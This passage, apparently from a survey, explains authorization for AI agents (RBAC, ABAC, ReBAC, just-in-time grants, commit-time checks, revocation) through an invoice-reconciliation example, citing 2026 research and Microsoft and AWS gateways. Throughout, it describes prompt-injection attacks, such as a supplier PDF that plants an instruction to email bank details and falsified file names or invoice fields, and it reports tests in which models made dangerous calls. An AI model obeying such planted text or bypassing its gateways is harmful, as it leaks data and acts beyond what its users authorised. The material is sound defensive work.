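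With a lifetime of 1 second and a clock error of 5 milliseconds, the limit is 1.01 seconds. If the manager withdraws the approval 0.2 seconds after issue, the ledger may still accept the correction for another 0.81 seconds. This is much shorter than ten minutes, but to close the gap completely, the approval service would have to be able to cancel reservations, or the two services would have to complete the write together. In the test above, every withdrawal came before the approval service had issued the reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested later withdrawals only with simulated clock steps.

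Very short reservation lifetimes cause some legitimate requests to fail. When 16 programs sent requests for different records to cloud servers, about 96% of the requests finished within 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, however long the reservation lasted, because the first write changed the record's version.

CommitGate, the monitor that Santos-Grueiro built to select a justification, was slightly slower than a simpler program that uses the same reservations. It added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check and an average of less than 1 millisecond to the complete process of 47 to 57 milliseconds. A company that does not yet use reservations would see a larger delay, since issuing one took a median of 26 to 30 milliseconds in a desktop test. Even that delay is minor for an agent that spends seconds on each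 step.

### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that under commit-time authorization every recorded action has a valid justification at the moment of the write. Further results cover the time limit on reservations and show that nobody can use a reservation twice. These guarantees depend on several conditions:

- Every protected action goes through the component that makes the check.
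- The check and the write happen in one indivisible step.
- The policy lists every fact that matters.
- Issuers are honest, give each justification a unique identifier and record the version for which they gave the approval.
- Nobody can forge the issuers' signatures.
- The clocks stay within the assumed error.

The first condition fails if Dana's agent can also reach the ledger's database through a command line. The third fails if the company forgets that a correction depends on the exchange rate.

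The proofs concern a model of the system and don't establish that the actual software matches it or recovers correctly from a crash. Santos-Grueiro also acknowledges that neither prototype with separate services meets the condition on honest issuers. One of them takes the record's version from what the agent observed, although the tests always used the correct value.

### Finding the work that is still running

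Checking each write prevents unauthorized changes, but the manager may also want to know when the withdrawal is complete. Agents leave work in many places, such as queues, scheduled jobs and other agents. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show why the usual confirmations are not enough:

| Confirmation | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| A service accepted the request to cancel | Work already in a queue or with another agent may finish |
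| The agent's program has stopped | Remote tasks and scheduled jobs may continue |
| The token no longer works | Other credentials created with it may still work, and services may finish operations they have already accepted |

A queued job can still change the ledger when all three are true. Zhu and Wang's procedure first stops anyone from issuing new authority under the withdrawn grant. Each service then installs a barrier at the point where actions take effect and reports which actions it accepted before the barrier. A coordinator matches the reports so that a job in transit between two services cannot be left out of both. Work may continue under a separate valid approval only if the system explicitly switches it to that approval.

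The procedure returns "finished", "not finished" or "unknown". If a service doesn't answer before the timeout, the result is "unknown". In simulated tests, stopping new authority or requesting cancellation did not prevent an already scheduled job from taking effect, but adding a barrier at the service did. The procedure needs a complete list of the services involved, and it can't confirm that work has ended at a service that offers no way to check.

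### What revocation cannot undo

If the agent sends the auditor a summary at minute 35 and Dana withdraws the permission at minute 36, the auditor still has the email. Dana can ask the auditor to delete it, but no access control system can enforce that. Zhou and Zhang point out that a missing acknowledgement can leave it uncertain whether a message went out, so Dana may not know whether there is anything to undo.

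Corrections to the ledger are easier to reverse, because an accountant can post an opposite entry. But that entry is a new action that needs its own permission, and the manager has just withdrawn permission to change the ledger. The company therefore has to decide in advance who may reverse an agent's changes. Reversing an entry also may not undo everything that followed from it, such as a payment to a supplier.

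Information is the hardest to take back. The permission to read contract 118 ended at minute 15, but the contract's terms remain in the model's context and can appear in the summary at minute 35. Deleting the context would remove the terms from the agent, but it would also remove the explanation of the mismatch that Dana needs. Santos-Grueiro says the guarantees of commit-time authorization don't cover information that has already leaked, so a company that wants to protect information has to check each disclosure before it happens.

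## Attackers who falsify the facts a decision depends on

A single-use reservation specifies the exact correction to the ledger, but it gives no protection if the approval behind it is false, because every check can work correctly on wrong information. Evaluations often exclude this problem. For example, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) assumes that identities, evidence and system records are protected, so its results don't measure resistance to an attacker who can alter them.

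### Who can write each fact

The four models read different facts, and outsiders have more influence over some of these than others.

| Model | Fact | Who normally sets it | How a supplier could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBAC | Role assignment | Administrators | By breaking into the role records or deceiving an administrator |
| ABAC | File names, labels, supplier names | Senders, employees and software | By writing them in a document |
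| | Stated purpose, risk score | The task system, or a language model | Through text that the model reads |
| ReBAC | Sharing links and links between records | Employees and software | By supplying details that software turns into a link |
| Just-in-time access | Reason for the request | The agent | Through any text the agent has read |

Insiders have more ways to attack than suppliers do. *An Insider Threat Mitigation Framework Using Attribute Based Access Control* (2023) considers insiders who forge attributes, assign new ones or change the policy itself. It also notes that attributes may come from outside the organisation, where errors are harder to prevent. One defence from the same researchers is to create decoy versions of sensitive objects and monitor access decisions for any use of them. Dana's company could add a fictional contract that no task needs, so any request for it would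 be a warning.

An attacker can also gain access by hiding a fact. In an example from *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (2013), a policy forbids Austrian members from reading documents that other Austrian members submitted. An Austrian who conceals that nationality can read them, and this is easiest for someone who has a second nationality to show. The legal department's rule against opening contracts "in dispute" has the same weakness, because deleting the dispute marker restores access. An older property called safety rules this out by requiring that a policy grant an incomplete request only if it would grant the complete one.

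### The planted invoice in each model

Under RBAC, the supplier's PDF can't change the agent's role. The attack can still succeed if the finance role permits email to outside addresses.

ABAC gives an attacker more facts to falsify through the PDF. The rule for contracts lets the agent read the contract of any supplier on the task's list. If the gateway takes suppliers' names from the text of their invoices, an invoice that names a competitor adds the competitor to the list, and the agent may then open the competitor's contract. The gateway should instead take the name from the supplier account that submitted the invoice. A purpose or risk score is just as vulnerable if a language model works it out from text that includes the PDF. Fixed labels such as SEAgent's are safer from this kind of manipulation because people check them before the agent starts.

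In the relationship graph, the path to contract 118 depends on its link to invoice 307. If the accounting software created that link from a contract number printed on the invoice, the supplier chose which contract the agent can reach. The software can prevent this by checking the number against the company's own purchase order. Links created by sharing need similar care, because if the agent may email anyone linked to the audit, everyone who can share the audit folder can add a recipient.

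With just-in-time access, the PDF can supply the reason the agent gives for its request. The agent might say it needs to email an outside address to confirm a supplier's bank details, which sounds plausible in a finance department.

### Forged facts and misused true ones

An attacker can forge a fact by naming the wrong supplier on an invoice. The defence is to control who can write the fact and to compare it with an independent record.

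The attacker doesn't need to forge anything to get the email with the bank details sent. Dana did start the task, the agent does hold the finance role, and the role permits email. The attacker gets the agent to misuse the access these true facts give it, as in Hardy's confused deputy. Pooled approvals are similar, since every approval in the pool is genuine. Better records don't help in these cases, so the company has to restrict what the call can do or take into account whose text prompted it.

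Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted content causes the agent to act with the user's authority. This is hard to prevent with an inbox, for example, because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can send text to it.

A document's text may not reveal whether an agent should act on it. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark for authorization decisions, includes pairs of cases with the same request, document and tool, but a different document author. The agent should carry out the document's action items, as the user asked, only in the case where a trusted colleague wrote it. A filter that reads only the document must give the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. The software that runs the agent therefore has to report the author separately.

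### What a signature proves

If the supplier signs the PDF, the company can verify that the supplier's key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the file since. But the price may still be wrong, and the PDF still contains the instruction to send bank details. *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2019) accordingly lists the veracity of attributes and their security as separate concerns.

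More elaborate cryptography has the same limit. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) presents a prototype in which an agent proves that its plan satisfies a policy without revealing its private attributes. Each proof covers one plan, so the agent needs a new proof when its plan changes. Creating a proof took about 0.35 seconds and verifying it took about 0.31 seconds, including program startup.

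They stress that a valid proof does not rule out three problems. The policy in the software may differ from what the organisation intended, the circumstances may change between the check and the action, and the agent may carry out a different action from the one in the proof. Their formal model ties each proof to its circumstances, but the prototype does not yet do so.

### Signed instructions and history

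Signatures are more useful for protecting an agent's own records. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) sign each instruction together with its policy and a reference to the instruction it came from. When an agent derives a new instruction, that instruction can permit only what the earlier instruction, the tool's policy and the organisation's policy all allow, so it never has more permissions than the one it came from.

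They also protect the agent's stored history with a hash chain. A hash function turns data into a short code, and any change to the data produces a different code. After each tool call, the system calculates:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result)

Here Hₙ is the code for the history so far, σ is the signature on the tool call, and ‖ joins the pieces. If someone inserts a false message saying that Dana approved a payment, the codes no longer match. Each call also includes the history's current sequence number, which rises by one with every step. If an attacker resends an old call, the gateway rejects the call because its number is out of date.

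The history can also hold signed attestations that particular steps happened. The ledger tool could require one from the approval system, so the words "the manager approved this" in a PDF would have no effect.

But the hostile PDF enters the history legitimately, because the agent did call a tool to read an invoice and the tool returned the invoice's actual contents. The hash chain preserves the planted instruction along with everything else. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method does not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions.

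They report that it detected every attack in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. They deferred the full evaluation details to a later version, so it is unclear how many cases these figures are based on. For attacks that reword a forbidden request, they also rely on a model that compares each instruction with the user's original one, and they classify that check as advisory.

### Identity checked outside the agent's host

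An attacker may pretend to be the user instead of altering the history. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, moves the identity check to a gateway on a separate machine, for which the agent has no credentials:

1. Dana's software signs each message with a secret key that the gateway also holds. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a single-use number.
2. The gateway verifies the signature, checks that the message is no more than five minutes old, and rejects a number it has seen before.
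3. It records Dana as the session's active user.
4. Each tool call must refer to Dana's latest verified message. The gateway then applies the rules for Dana's role and for the call's arguments.

Text that claims to come from the company's owner does not change the recorded identity. The defence in *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) likewise takes the user's identity from the authenticated session and ignores any claims about identity or authorization in the request.

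Kodathala tested whether 15 models would refuse dangerous calls without such a gateway, using eight attack scenarios with five runs of each. A model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous call even once. The 14 models tested on all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them, and the most expensive model refused only half. The gateway blocked every dangerous call and took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. Kodathala notes that this follows directly from a policy that reserves those tools for the owner. With the gateway, the result no longer depends on the choice of model.

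A second test shows what the identity check adds. It used nine cases based on an earlier study of attacks on live agents:

| Design | Cases blocked |
|---|---|
| Identity check and rules on arguments | 9 of 9 |
| Rules on arguments only | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens only | 0 of 9 |

In the five cases that the rules on arguments missed, someone other than the owner tried to use a tool that the owner may use. Without a verified identity, the system has to allow the tool for both people or for neither. Kodathala reimplemented the logic of the two simpler designs instead of running existing products. Delegation tokens are also meant to work alongside a policy, so their score of zero is a little unfair.

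The identity check protects Dana much less. The PDF misleads the agent while Dana is the active user, so the gateway correctly attributes the resulting email to Dana's session. Kodathala found the same problem on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the user and the planted instruction share one identity. The gateway used a list of known payees, rather than the identity check, to block all seven calls that served the attacker. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. No attack in this test succeeded even without the gateway, so the gateway only made the agents less useful.

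The gateway also has to be the only route to sensitive tools. In tests with two agent programs, the model used the programs' built-in tools when they were available and never consulted the gateway. To prevent this, a company can block every other network route and keep all credentials on the gateway. Because of the shared key, the gateway could also produce Dana's signature itself, so the signature would not convince an outside auditor who distrusts the company.

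### Authority for each field of a call

Even when the user is genuine, parts of a call may come from an attacker. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes a gate, CXI, that checks each part separately. In Dana's task, the rules for emailing the summary might be:

| Part of the call | What may determine it |
|---|---|
| Tool | The company's tool list and the policy for the task |
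| Recipient | The company directory |
| Invoice number in the subject line | The PDF, after a trusted program has validated the number |
| Quotation from the invoice | The PDF, as text that no program will act on |
| Whether to send the email, and how often | A permission for this particular call |

A protected field is one that affects what the call does, such as the recipient. Let W be text that an attacker could have written, X a protected field and D a validated value. The rule is:

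W ↛ X unless W → D → X

A value from untrusted text may enter a protected field only after a trusted program has validated it for that field. Santos-Grueiro calls the validated value a typed release. An invoice number released for the subject line can't fill the recipient field or count as an approval. Quoted text can stay in a summary, but it becomes untrusted input again if another agent reads it.

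The rule applies to choices influenced by untrusted content as well as to values copied from it. If text in the PDF leads the agent to choose the email tool, that choice is untrusted even though the tool's name comes from the company's own list. The decision to make the call needs separate authority, because an attacker could otherwise have the agent repeat a valid call a hundred times.

For text that another program will execute, such as a database command, the gate checks the resulting change. In Dana's ledger, it would authorize changing entry 52 from €900 to €870, but a command that also changed entry 53 would fail.

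The models do propose calls that need blocking. When four open models wrote 240 actions in free form, 45 contained a field value without proper authority. The gate stopped all of them. On 400 coding tasks, no unauthorized field, effect or call got past it:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed safely | 231 |
| Model's output could not be parsed | 73 |
| No authorization for the effect | 61 |
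| Action ran but did not complete the task | 35 |

Some of the 61 tasks without authorization may have involved useful work that the gate stopped.

In a smaller comparison, CXI blocked all 20 attacks. A simplified check of where each argument came from blocked 12 and missed attacks on the decision to make a call. Both allowed all six legitimate actions.

These results depend on correct rules, which take a lot of work to write. Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, and their validators needed 141 tests. An audit of the first version produced 18 findings, including approvals written in ordinary language and validated values with no fixed destination.

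The gate also needs an accurate record of what influenced each field. With an open model, the company can control which text the model uses to generate a protected field. It can't see inside a model that another company hosts, so it has to have one model read the untrusted text and pass on only validated values, then fill the protected fields in a separate step that has no access to that text.

### Pincer: file names as false evidence

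CXI works best with structured calls. A coding agent often uses a command line, where one harmless-looking command can start a program that opens many files. *Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) therefore controls access to the files themselves, whichever command or program opens them. The operating system blocks each file until a second language model, called the digital twin, grants access, which lasts until the task ends.

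The twin learns from the user's earlier requests and the files the agent used for them, so the user doesn't have to write rules or answer a prompt for every file. But file names can't be trusted. Suppose an attacker adds a file to a shared software project and names it as if it were a corrected tax return. When the user asks for a summary of tax documents, the agent may assume the file is a misplaced tax document and request it. A judge that reads the name may make the same mistake.

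Pincer hides the names by replacing each segment of a file path with a code, which a pseudorandom function computes from the segment and a secret key. Without the key, the codes look random. For example, "taxes/return2025.txt" might become "a3321a/77a111". The same segment always gets the same code, so the twin can still match a folder to the agent's earlier tax work, but the codes hide whether a file in another folder has "tax" in its name. A hash without a key would be weaker, because the model may have learned the hashes of common words in training.

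### Three votes and grant integrity

Some decisions require more information than coded names. A rule against opening files that contain passwords, for instance, can't work unless something reads the file. The twin therefore votes three times on each request, with different information:

| Vote | What the twin sees | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's requests and approvals, the coded history of file use, and the coded request | To decide without free text from outsiders |
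| 2 | All of that, plus the file's contents, the agent's reason and its earlier requests in the session | To apply rules about contents |
| 3 | The same as vote 1, plus a policy written when the task began | To detect a task that is growing beyond the user's request |

All three votes must be in favour. The twin writes the policy for vote 3 from the real file names, which are coded afterward, so a misleading name can affect the policy. The policy gets a separate vote for this reason. Rathee and colleagues accept the risk because the real names contain useful information, and they report that using them reduced attack success from 40% to 20%.

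The aim of this design is a property called grant integrity. Let t be the trusted context, a the coded context and u the untrusted context. Let r stand for the random choices the model makes while producing its answer. A decision procedure D has grant integrity if, for every r:

D(t, a, u; r) = grant ⟹ D(t, a, ⊥; r) = grant

The symbol ⊥ means that the untrusted context is empty. Under grant integrity, untrusted text can cause a request to be refused, but it can't get a request granted that would be refused without it. Grant integrity concerns access gained by adding untrusted facts, while safety, an older property, concerns access gained by leaving facts out.

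For Pincer, the right-hand side is the answer in vote 1. The proof is that Pincer grants a request only if all three votes are in favour. Vote 1 uses only t and a, so its answer would be the same with no untrusted text.

The theorem doesn't show that vote 1 is right. A model that approved most requests would also satisfy it, and the attacker would then have to win only the other two votes, both of which untrusted information can influence. The codes preserve the folder structure, so a hostile file in a folder that the agent often uses still looks familiar. The user's messages count as trusted, so if Dana pastes a supplier's email into a request, the supplier's text reaches vote 1.

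### How well Pincer works

Testing Pincer requires a record of one user's work over many days. Rathee and colleagues found no suitable dataset, so they used language models to create two fictional users:

| | Software developer | Litigator |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 33 | 95 |
| Earlier requests to learn from | 40 | 60 |
| Attack cases | 66 | 72 |
| Harmless cases | 81 | 80 |
| Model used | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Muse Spark 1.2 |

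The next table shows how often each system granted access, counting only cases in which the agent asked for the file at issue. NanoClaw, the underlying agent, has no gate, so its row reflects the agent's own behaviour.

| System | Developer: attacks | Developer: harmless | Litigator: attacks | Litigator: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoClaw | 93.2% | 72.8% | 41.0% | 95.6% |
| Judge with general rules | 48.9% | 98.1% | 30.9% | 93.7% |
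| Judge that also learns from history | 61.9% | 98.1% | 32.6% | 96.2% |
| Conseca, adapted to files | 63.5% | 91.3% | 16.0% | 98.1% |
| Gemini CLI's version of Conseca, adapted to files | 59.8% | 94.8% | 18.2% | 96.9% |
| Pincer | 28.4% | 89.7% | 8.1% | 90.9% |
| Pincer, with the policy also in vote 2 | 32.2% | 92.9% | 9.7% | 89.5% |

Pincer let through a little over half as many attacks as the best alternative for each user, but it refused about one harmless request in ten. The judge that learned from history did worse against attacks than the one with only general rules, perhaps because attackers could use untrusted text to influence the notes it kept.

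Pincer is still far from secure. For the developer, it granted more than a quarter of the attackers' requests. The litigator's figure was lower, but the two users also had different models, so the difference doesn't show that legal work is easier to protect. Pincer had its clearest advantage against files named and placed to look misfiled, but there were only 13 such cases across both users.

Pincer also uses more tokens. The other systems with a gate used roughly two to five times as many tokens as NanoClaw, and Pincer used two to three times as many as those systems. About half of Pincer's token use comes from the twin's reasoning, which goes through the whole history for every request. An agent that needs five files also has to make five separate requests. Rathee and colleagues expect to reduce token use by condensing the history into standing rules and batching requests.

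The prototype controls only access to files, not what the agent does with a file after opening it. If Dana's agent has a legitimate reason to read the supplier records, Pincer won't stop it from emailing the bank details. Rathee and colleagues recommend combining Pincer with a check on tool calls.

### When the work depends on untrusted facts

One objection to these defences is that an agent has to respond to what outsiders write. The price mismatch that leads Dana's agent to contract 118 comes from a supplier's invoice, and a system that ignored the invoice would miss it. For a similar reason, Rathee and colleagues criticise designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads outside text.

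Pincer has a milder form of the problem. Dana's request doesn't mention contracts, so if no earlier reconciliation used the legal department's folder, there is little basis for vote 1 to grant access to contract 118. The invoice and the agent's stated reason explain why the contract is needed, but only vote 2 can use them, and it can't override vote 1. If the twin keeps refusing a file that the agent needs, the system can ask the user. The objection is therefore partly right, because strict exclusion means the system sometimes has to interrupt the user when the agent discovers a legitimate need for a file.

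Signed instructions have a similar effect. If Dana's original instruction doesn't permit access to contracts, no instruction derived from it can. Access requires a new instruction from someone authorized to grant it.

But as Zhou and Zhang argue, a fact can influence a decision without carrying any authority. CXI's typed releases are one way to do this. A trusted program could compare invoice 307 with the ledger, find the supplier's contract in the company's records and release its number, 118, for use in one read request. The invoice then helps determine which contract the agent reads, but not which tool it uses or whom it emails. Santos-Grueiro found that the gate wrongly blocked none of the 270 steps in 100 test workflows. These workflows used releases defined in advance, so the result doesn't show how the gate handles unexpected cases.

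Another option is to limit what the agent can affect, but let it choose its methods. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that may rebook a trip or issue a refund, but only for one customer, up to a set amount and within a set period. If the rebooking fails, the agent can try another way, but it can't extend its access to other customers. A manager agent can also delegate work without treating the other agent's summary as a new source of authority. Dana's agent could change how it compares invoices, or ask a second agent to translate one, without further approval.

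Contract 118 is a harder case because reading it is a new effect. The company has to decide how much evidence to require before allowing the read, which can depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a false mismatch leads the agent to read one contract, the contract's terms stay inside the company as long as the agent can't send them out. So a validated mismatch may be enough to allow that read, but text from a supplier should never be enough to add an email recipient.

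## Combining the models in one system

Each model gives Dana's agent too much or too little access at some point in the job. Surapani and colleagues conclude that authorization for agents has to be hybrid, with roles for broad entitlements, relationships for particular records, attributes for the circumstances of a call, and narrow credentials for delegated work. These are hard to combine without making the rules unreadable or the checks too slow.

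### Five checks on one call

A combined system could put the agent's request for contract 118 through five layers:

| Layer | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | May a finance agent ever read a contract? | Yes |
| Relationship | Do recorded links connect this agent to contract 118 through Dana? | Yes, through invoice 307 |
| Attributes | Is the task a reconciliation, and did this supplier send a March invoice? | Yes |
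| Short grant | Has a reviewer approved this read for this task? | Yes, at minute 14 |
| Check at the moment of effect | Does all of this still hold as the store releases the contract? | Yes |

The system should apply the fixed rules before it asks a reviewer, so that nobody spends time on a request that would be refused anyway for exceeding the ceiling.

The last layer, the commit-time check, catches changes that happen after the other checks. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* points out that permission for a single action can go out of date even when the agent's general authority hasn't changed.

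### Why a call has to pass every layer

If approval from any one layer were enough, the finance role's permission to send outside email would let the bank details out. When every layer has to agree, the permitted calls are the intersection of what each layer permits:

permitted = ceiling ∩ links ∩ attributes ∩ grant

Adding a layer can then only reduce the calls an agent is allowed to make. A reviewer in the legal department can't override the ceiling either, so if it excludes contracts, an administrator has to raise it first.

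The ceiling can include more permissions than an ordinary role. With roles alone, adding "read contracts" to the finance role opened the legal archive to every finance agent. In the combined system, an agent with that permission can read a contract only if the other layers also allow it. The ceiling should still exclude permissions that finance work never needs, in case another layer fails.

Five layers may protect less than their number suggests because they often rely on the same facts. If each layer wrongly allowed 20% of harmful calls, the share passing all five would be as low as 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03% only if the layers' errors were independent. If the link to contract 118, the supplier list and the reviewer's screen all take the contract number from the supplier's invoice, one false number causes errors in three layers at once.

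### How under-grants accumulate

Wrongful refusals add up because any one layer can block a call. Suppose each of the five layers wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate calls, again independently. A legitimate call passes all five with probability 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904, so the system refuses almost 10% of legitimate calls. A job with ten legitimate calls would finish without a wrongful refusal only about 36% of the time.

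When two layers under-grant the same call, it counts only once toward the combined total. In Noyan's test, the role ceiling and the classifier never erred on the same call, so the total was the sum of their under-grants.

The company should record which layer caused each refusal, because the remedies differ. An administrator can raise a ceiling, a missing link needs a correction in the accounting records, and an expired grant only needs renewal.

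### The invoice task under each model

In the table, RBAC means a single finance role that covers invoices, the ledger and outside email. The attribute rules check the task's purpose, the supplier list, the email recipient and the manager's approval. ReBAC follows links from Dana, the task and the audit. Just-in-time access starts with the invoices, read access to the ledger and email to the auditor, and adds the rest on request. The combination uses the same rules, with an upper limit on access that also includes contracts.

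| Minute and step | RBAC | ABAC | ReBAC | Just-in-time | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: Read a March invoice | Allow: the role covers invoices | Allow: the purpose is reconciliation | Allow: Dana handles the invoice | Allow: the first grant covers it | Allow: every layer agrees |
| 12: Read contract 118 | Refuse: the role excludes contracts | Allow: the supplier is on the list | Allow: Dana handles invoice 307 | Allow once: the reviewer sees the mismatch | Allow once: every layer agrees |
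| 16: Read the contract of a supplier whose invoice matches | Refuse: the role excludes contracts | Allow: the supplier is on the list | Allow: Dana handles an invoice under it | Refuse: the reviewer sees no mismatch | Refuse: there is no grant |
| 17: Email bank details to the address in the PDF | Allow: the role covers outside email | Refuse: the recipient is not the auditor | Refuse: the address has no link to the audit | Refuse: the address is outside the grant | Refuse: only the ceiling allows it |
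| 26: Post a correction that passed its check at minute 24 | Allow: the role covers the ledger | Allow: the approval was valid at minute 24 | Allow: the link existed at minute 24 | Allow: the token lasts until minute 35 | Refuse: the last check finds the approval withdrawn |
| 35: Email the summary to the auditor | Allow: the role covers outside email | Allow: the recipient is the auditor | Allow: the auditor is linked to the audit | Allow: the first grant covers it | Allow: every layer agrees |

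The combination decides correctly in all six rows, but in two of them it depends on a single layer. At minute 16, only the reviewer keeps the agent from an unnecessary contract, and at minute 26, only the last check stops the correction. A deliberately misstated price would still get past every layer at minute 12.

### Where the checks run

The layers can't all run in one place, as Surapani and colleagues illustrate with a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The agent proposes to look up the salary and then email it. The user delegated only permission to read the calendar, so the system can refuse both calls without recognising the invitation as an attack.

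In a less clear case, such as an assistant that may also send email, the result depends on where the check runs:

| Place | What it can see or stop |
|---|---|
| Next to the model | The proposed call, but not where its contents came from, unless another component reports this |
| Around the email tool | The recipient, but not the invitation |
| At the mail service's gateway | A valid token and an outside recipient, so it must allow all such messages or none |
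| In the software that runs the agent | The whole history, including the invitation, but only calls that pass through it |
| Inside the mail service | Every message, whatever route the call took, but little about the task |

A combined system therefore needs at least one check that can use the agent's history and another that no call can bypass. Information has to pass between these checks, and some of it can be lost.

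### From a precise policy to a coarse credential

Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records this policy correctly, but then issues a credential that lets the agent send any mail. The mail service verifies the credential and delivers whatever the agent sends. Each component follows its own rules, but none enforces the user's limits on recipient and content.

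They state the condition that would rule this out:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

| Symbol | Meaning | For Dana's summary |
|---|---|---|
| P | The approved policy | Send the summary to the auditor |
| M(P) | The credentials and rules that implement it | A token for sending mail |
| E(M(P)) | Every effect those controls allow | Any message to any address |
| α | A translation of those effects into the policy's terms | The recipient and content of each message |
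| ⟦P⟧ | Every effect the policy permits | The summary, sent to the auditor |

The approved policy must permit every effect that the controls allow. The token allows the agent to send a message with bank details to the address in the PDF, but the policy does not, so the condition fails. The controls don't have to allow everything the policy permits. Blocking some permitted messages prevents useful work but doesn't break the policy.

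The condition concerns what the agent could do, so a successful run can't show that the condition is met. Dana's agent might send only the summary and still hold a token that lets it send anything. Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to cover unauthorized effects that remain possible, as well as those that occur.

A company can close the gap in two ways. It can put the limits into the credential using Rich Authorization Requests, a published OAuth extension. Surapani and colleagues point out that this works only if the issuer and the service share a vocabulary for such limits. Alternatively, the gateway can hold the general mail credential without sharing it and forward only messages that match the policy. Using the gateway is easier when another company runs the mail service.

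Both repairs depend on knowing what a tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, the recipients and the changes it may make. The check can miss a violation if a contract omits an effect, and it may block legitimate work if the contract lists an effect the tool never has. Contracts also go out of date. If the email tool starts storing a copy of every message with an outside analytics company, its name and arguments stay the same, but each summary now reaches a company Dana never approved.

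Software can check the condition only if the policy and the contracts use a language restricted enough that a program can always reach an answer, the translation α includes every effect, and the tool cannot bypass the controls.

### Two agents and one purchase

Limits can also fail when an agent divides its work among other agents. In another example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents, each with a limit of one. Both stay within their own limits but together buy two items.

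The limit belongs to the task, so the agents need a shared record of how much of it remains. An atomic reservation checks that record and updates it in one indivisible step, as with the allowance for contracts:

1. Agent A asks to reserve a purchase. The system finds that one remains and reduces the count to zero.
2. Agent B asks to reserve a purchase. The count is zero, so the system refuses.
3. Agent A buys the item, and the system marks the reservation as used. If the shop confirms that the order failed, the system restores the count to one.

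Retries complicate this. If Agent A sends the order and the connection times out, the shop may still have completed the purchase, so a second attempt could buy a second item. The usual remedy is to give every attempt the same identifier so the shop can recognise a repeated order and ignore it. This works only if the agent repeats the same request. An agent may instead respond to a timeout by changing the order, splitting it in two or going to another shop, and none of these attempts would match the original.

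The reservation is also a problem while the outcome is unknown, because releasing it could lead to a second purchase and holding it indefinitely could block useful work. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the unresolved order and treating the item as possibly bought until the shop reports what happened. Revoking the grant would prevent another attempt but would not show whether the first one succeeded.

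Some actions are safe to repeat. If Dana's agent sets ledger entry 52 to €870 twice, the result is the same as setting it once, but if it subtracts €30 twice instead of once, the entry is €30 too low.

Limits on information are harder to share among agents than limits on purchases, because a system can count purchases but has no comparable count of what an agent could infer. If one agent reads a calendar and another reads emails and location data, the combined data may reveal a relationship that no single source disclosed. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of mechanisms and found none that limits such combined knowledge based on the original task.

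### Two architectures in use

Engineers at Microsoft describe a layered system in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*. It controls agents that help run a large cloud provider's network. Each agent operation carries a token from the person who delegated the work, the agent's own identity, and context such as the incident that prompted it. The agent may do only what all three permit. The system then checks five levels, and any of them can refuse:

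| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Platform | The caller must belong to a certain security group |
| Tool | The agent may use the service that maps the network, but not the one that reaches devices |
| Function | It may look up a device, but not change its configuration |
| Parameter | It may not name a production environment |
| Context | It may act only during an active incident, on at most ten devices |

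Agents can't change the core platform or devices, so an agent that finds a fix passes it to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written and reviewed. Playbooks can receive extra permissions for up to eight hours. Several people must approve each operation that changes production, and an agent can't start the approval process.

Over eight months, the system governed more than 20 agents and recorded no unauthorized change. That is weak evidence that its checks work, since the agents had no permission to change the most sensitive systems. The rate of wrongful refusals is more informative. The system blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations, or one or two of the 450 operations agents performed each day. Its checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average. So five levels need not block much legitimate work, at least for agents that mostly read from known services.

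The engineers also let the team that owns each tool write its rules, which cut the median time for a rule change from 5.3 days to 0.8 days. Faster changes help when an agent's work outgrows its permissions, although Dana's agent would still have finished its job long before the rule changed. But the person who delegated the work must have an active session, so an agent may be unable to respond to an incident at night. The rules also don't fully cover cases where one agent uses another's output.

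The architecture uses roles to cap permissions, along with attribute conditions and short-lived grants. The only relationship it uses is the one between an agent and the person it acts for. It also compares an agent's actions with expected patterns before committing changes, but that check doesn't establish that an approval is still in force.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a more general system. Its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between agents and their tools that blocks every call unless a rule permits it. If one rule permits a call and another forbids it, the gateway blocks the call (deny-overrides). Customers have been able to use these rules since March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

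The rules combine facts that the model can't alter with values that it supplies. In one example, a shop's agent may give a bulk discount if the customer has platinum status and orders at least 50 items. The status comes from the customer's login token. The quantity comes from the model's tool call, so the rule treats it only as a value to restrict. The gateway also hides tools from the model if the rules would always refuse them.

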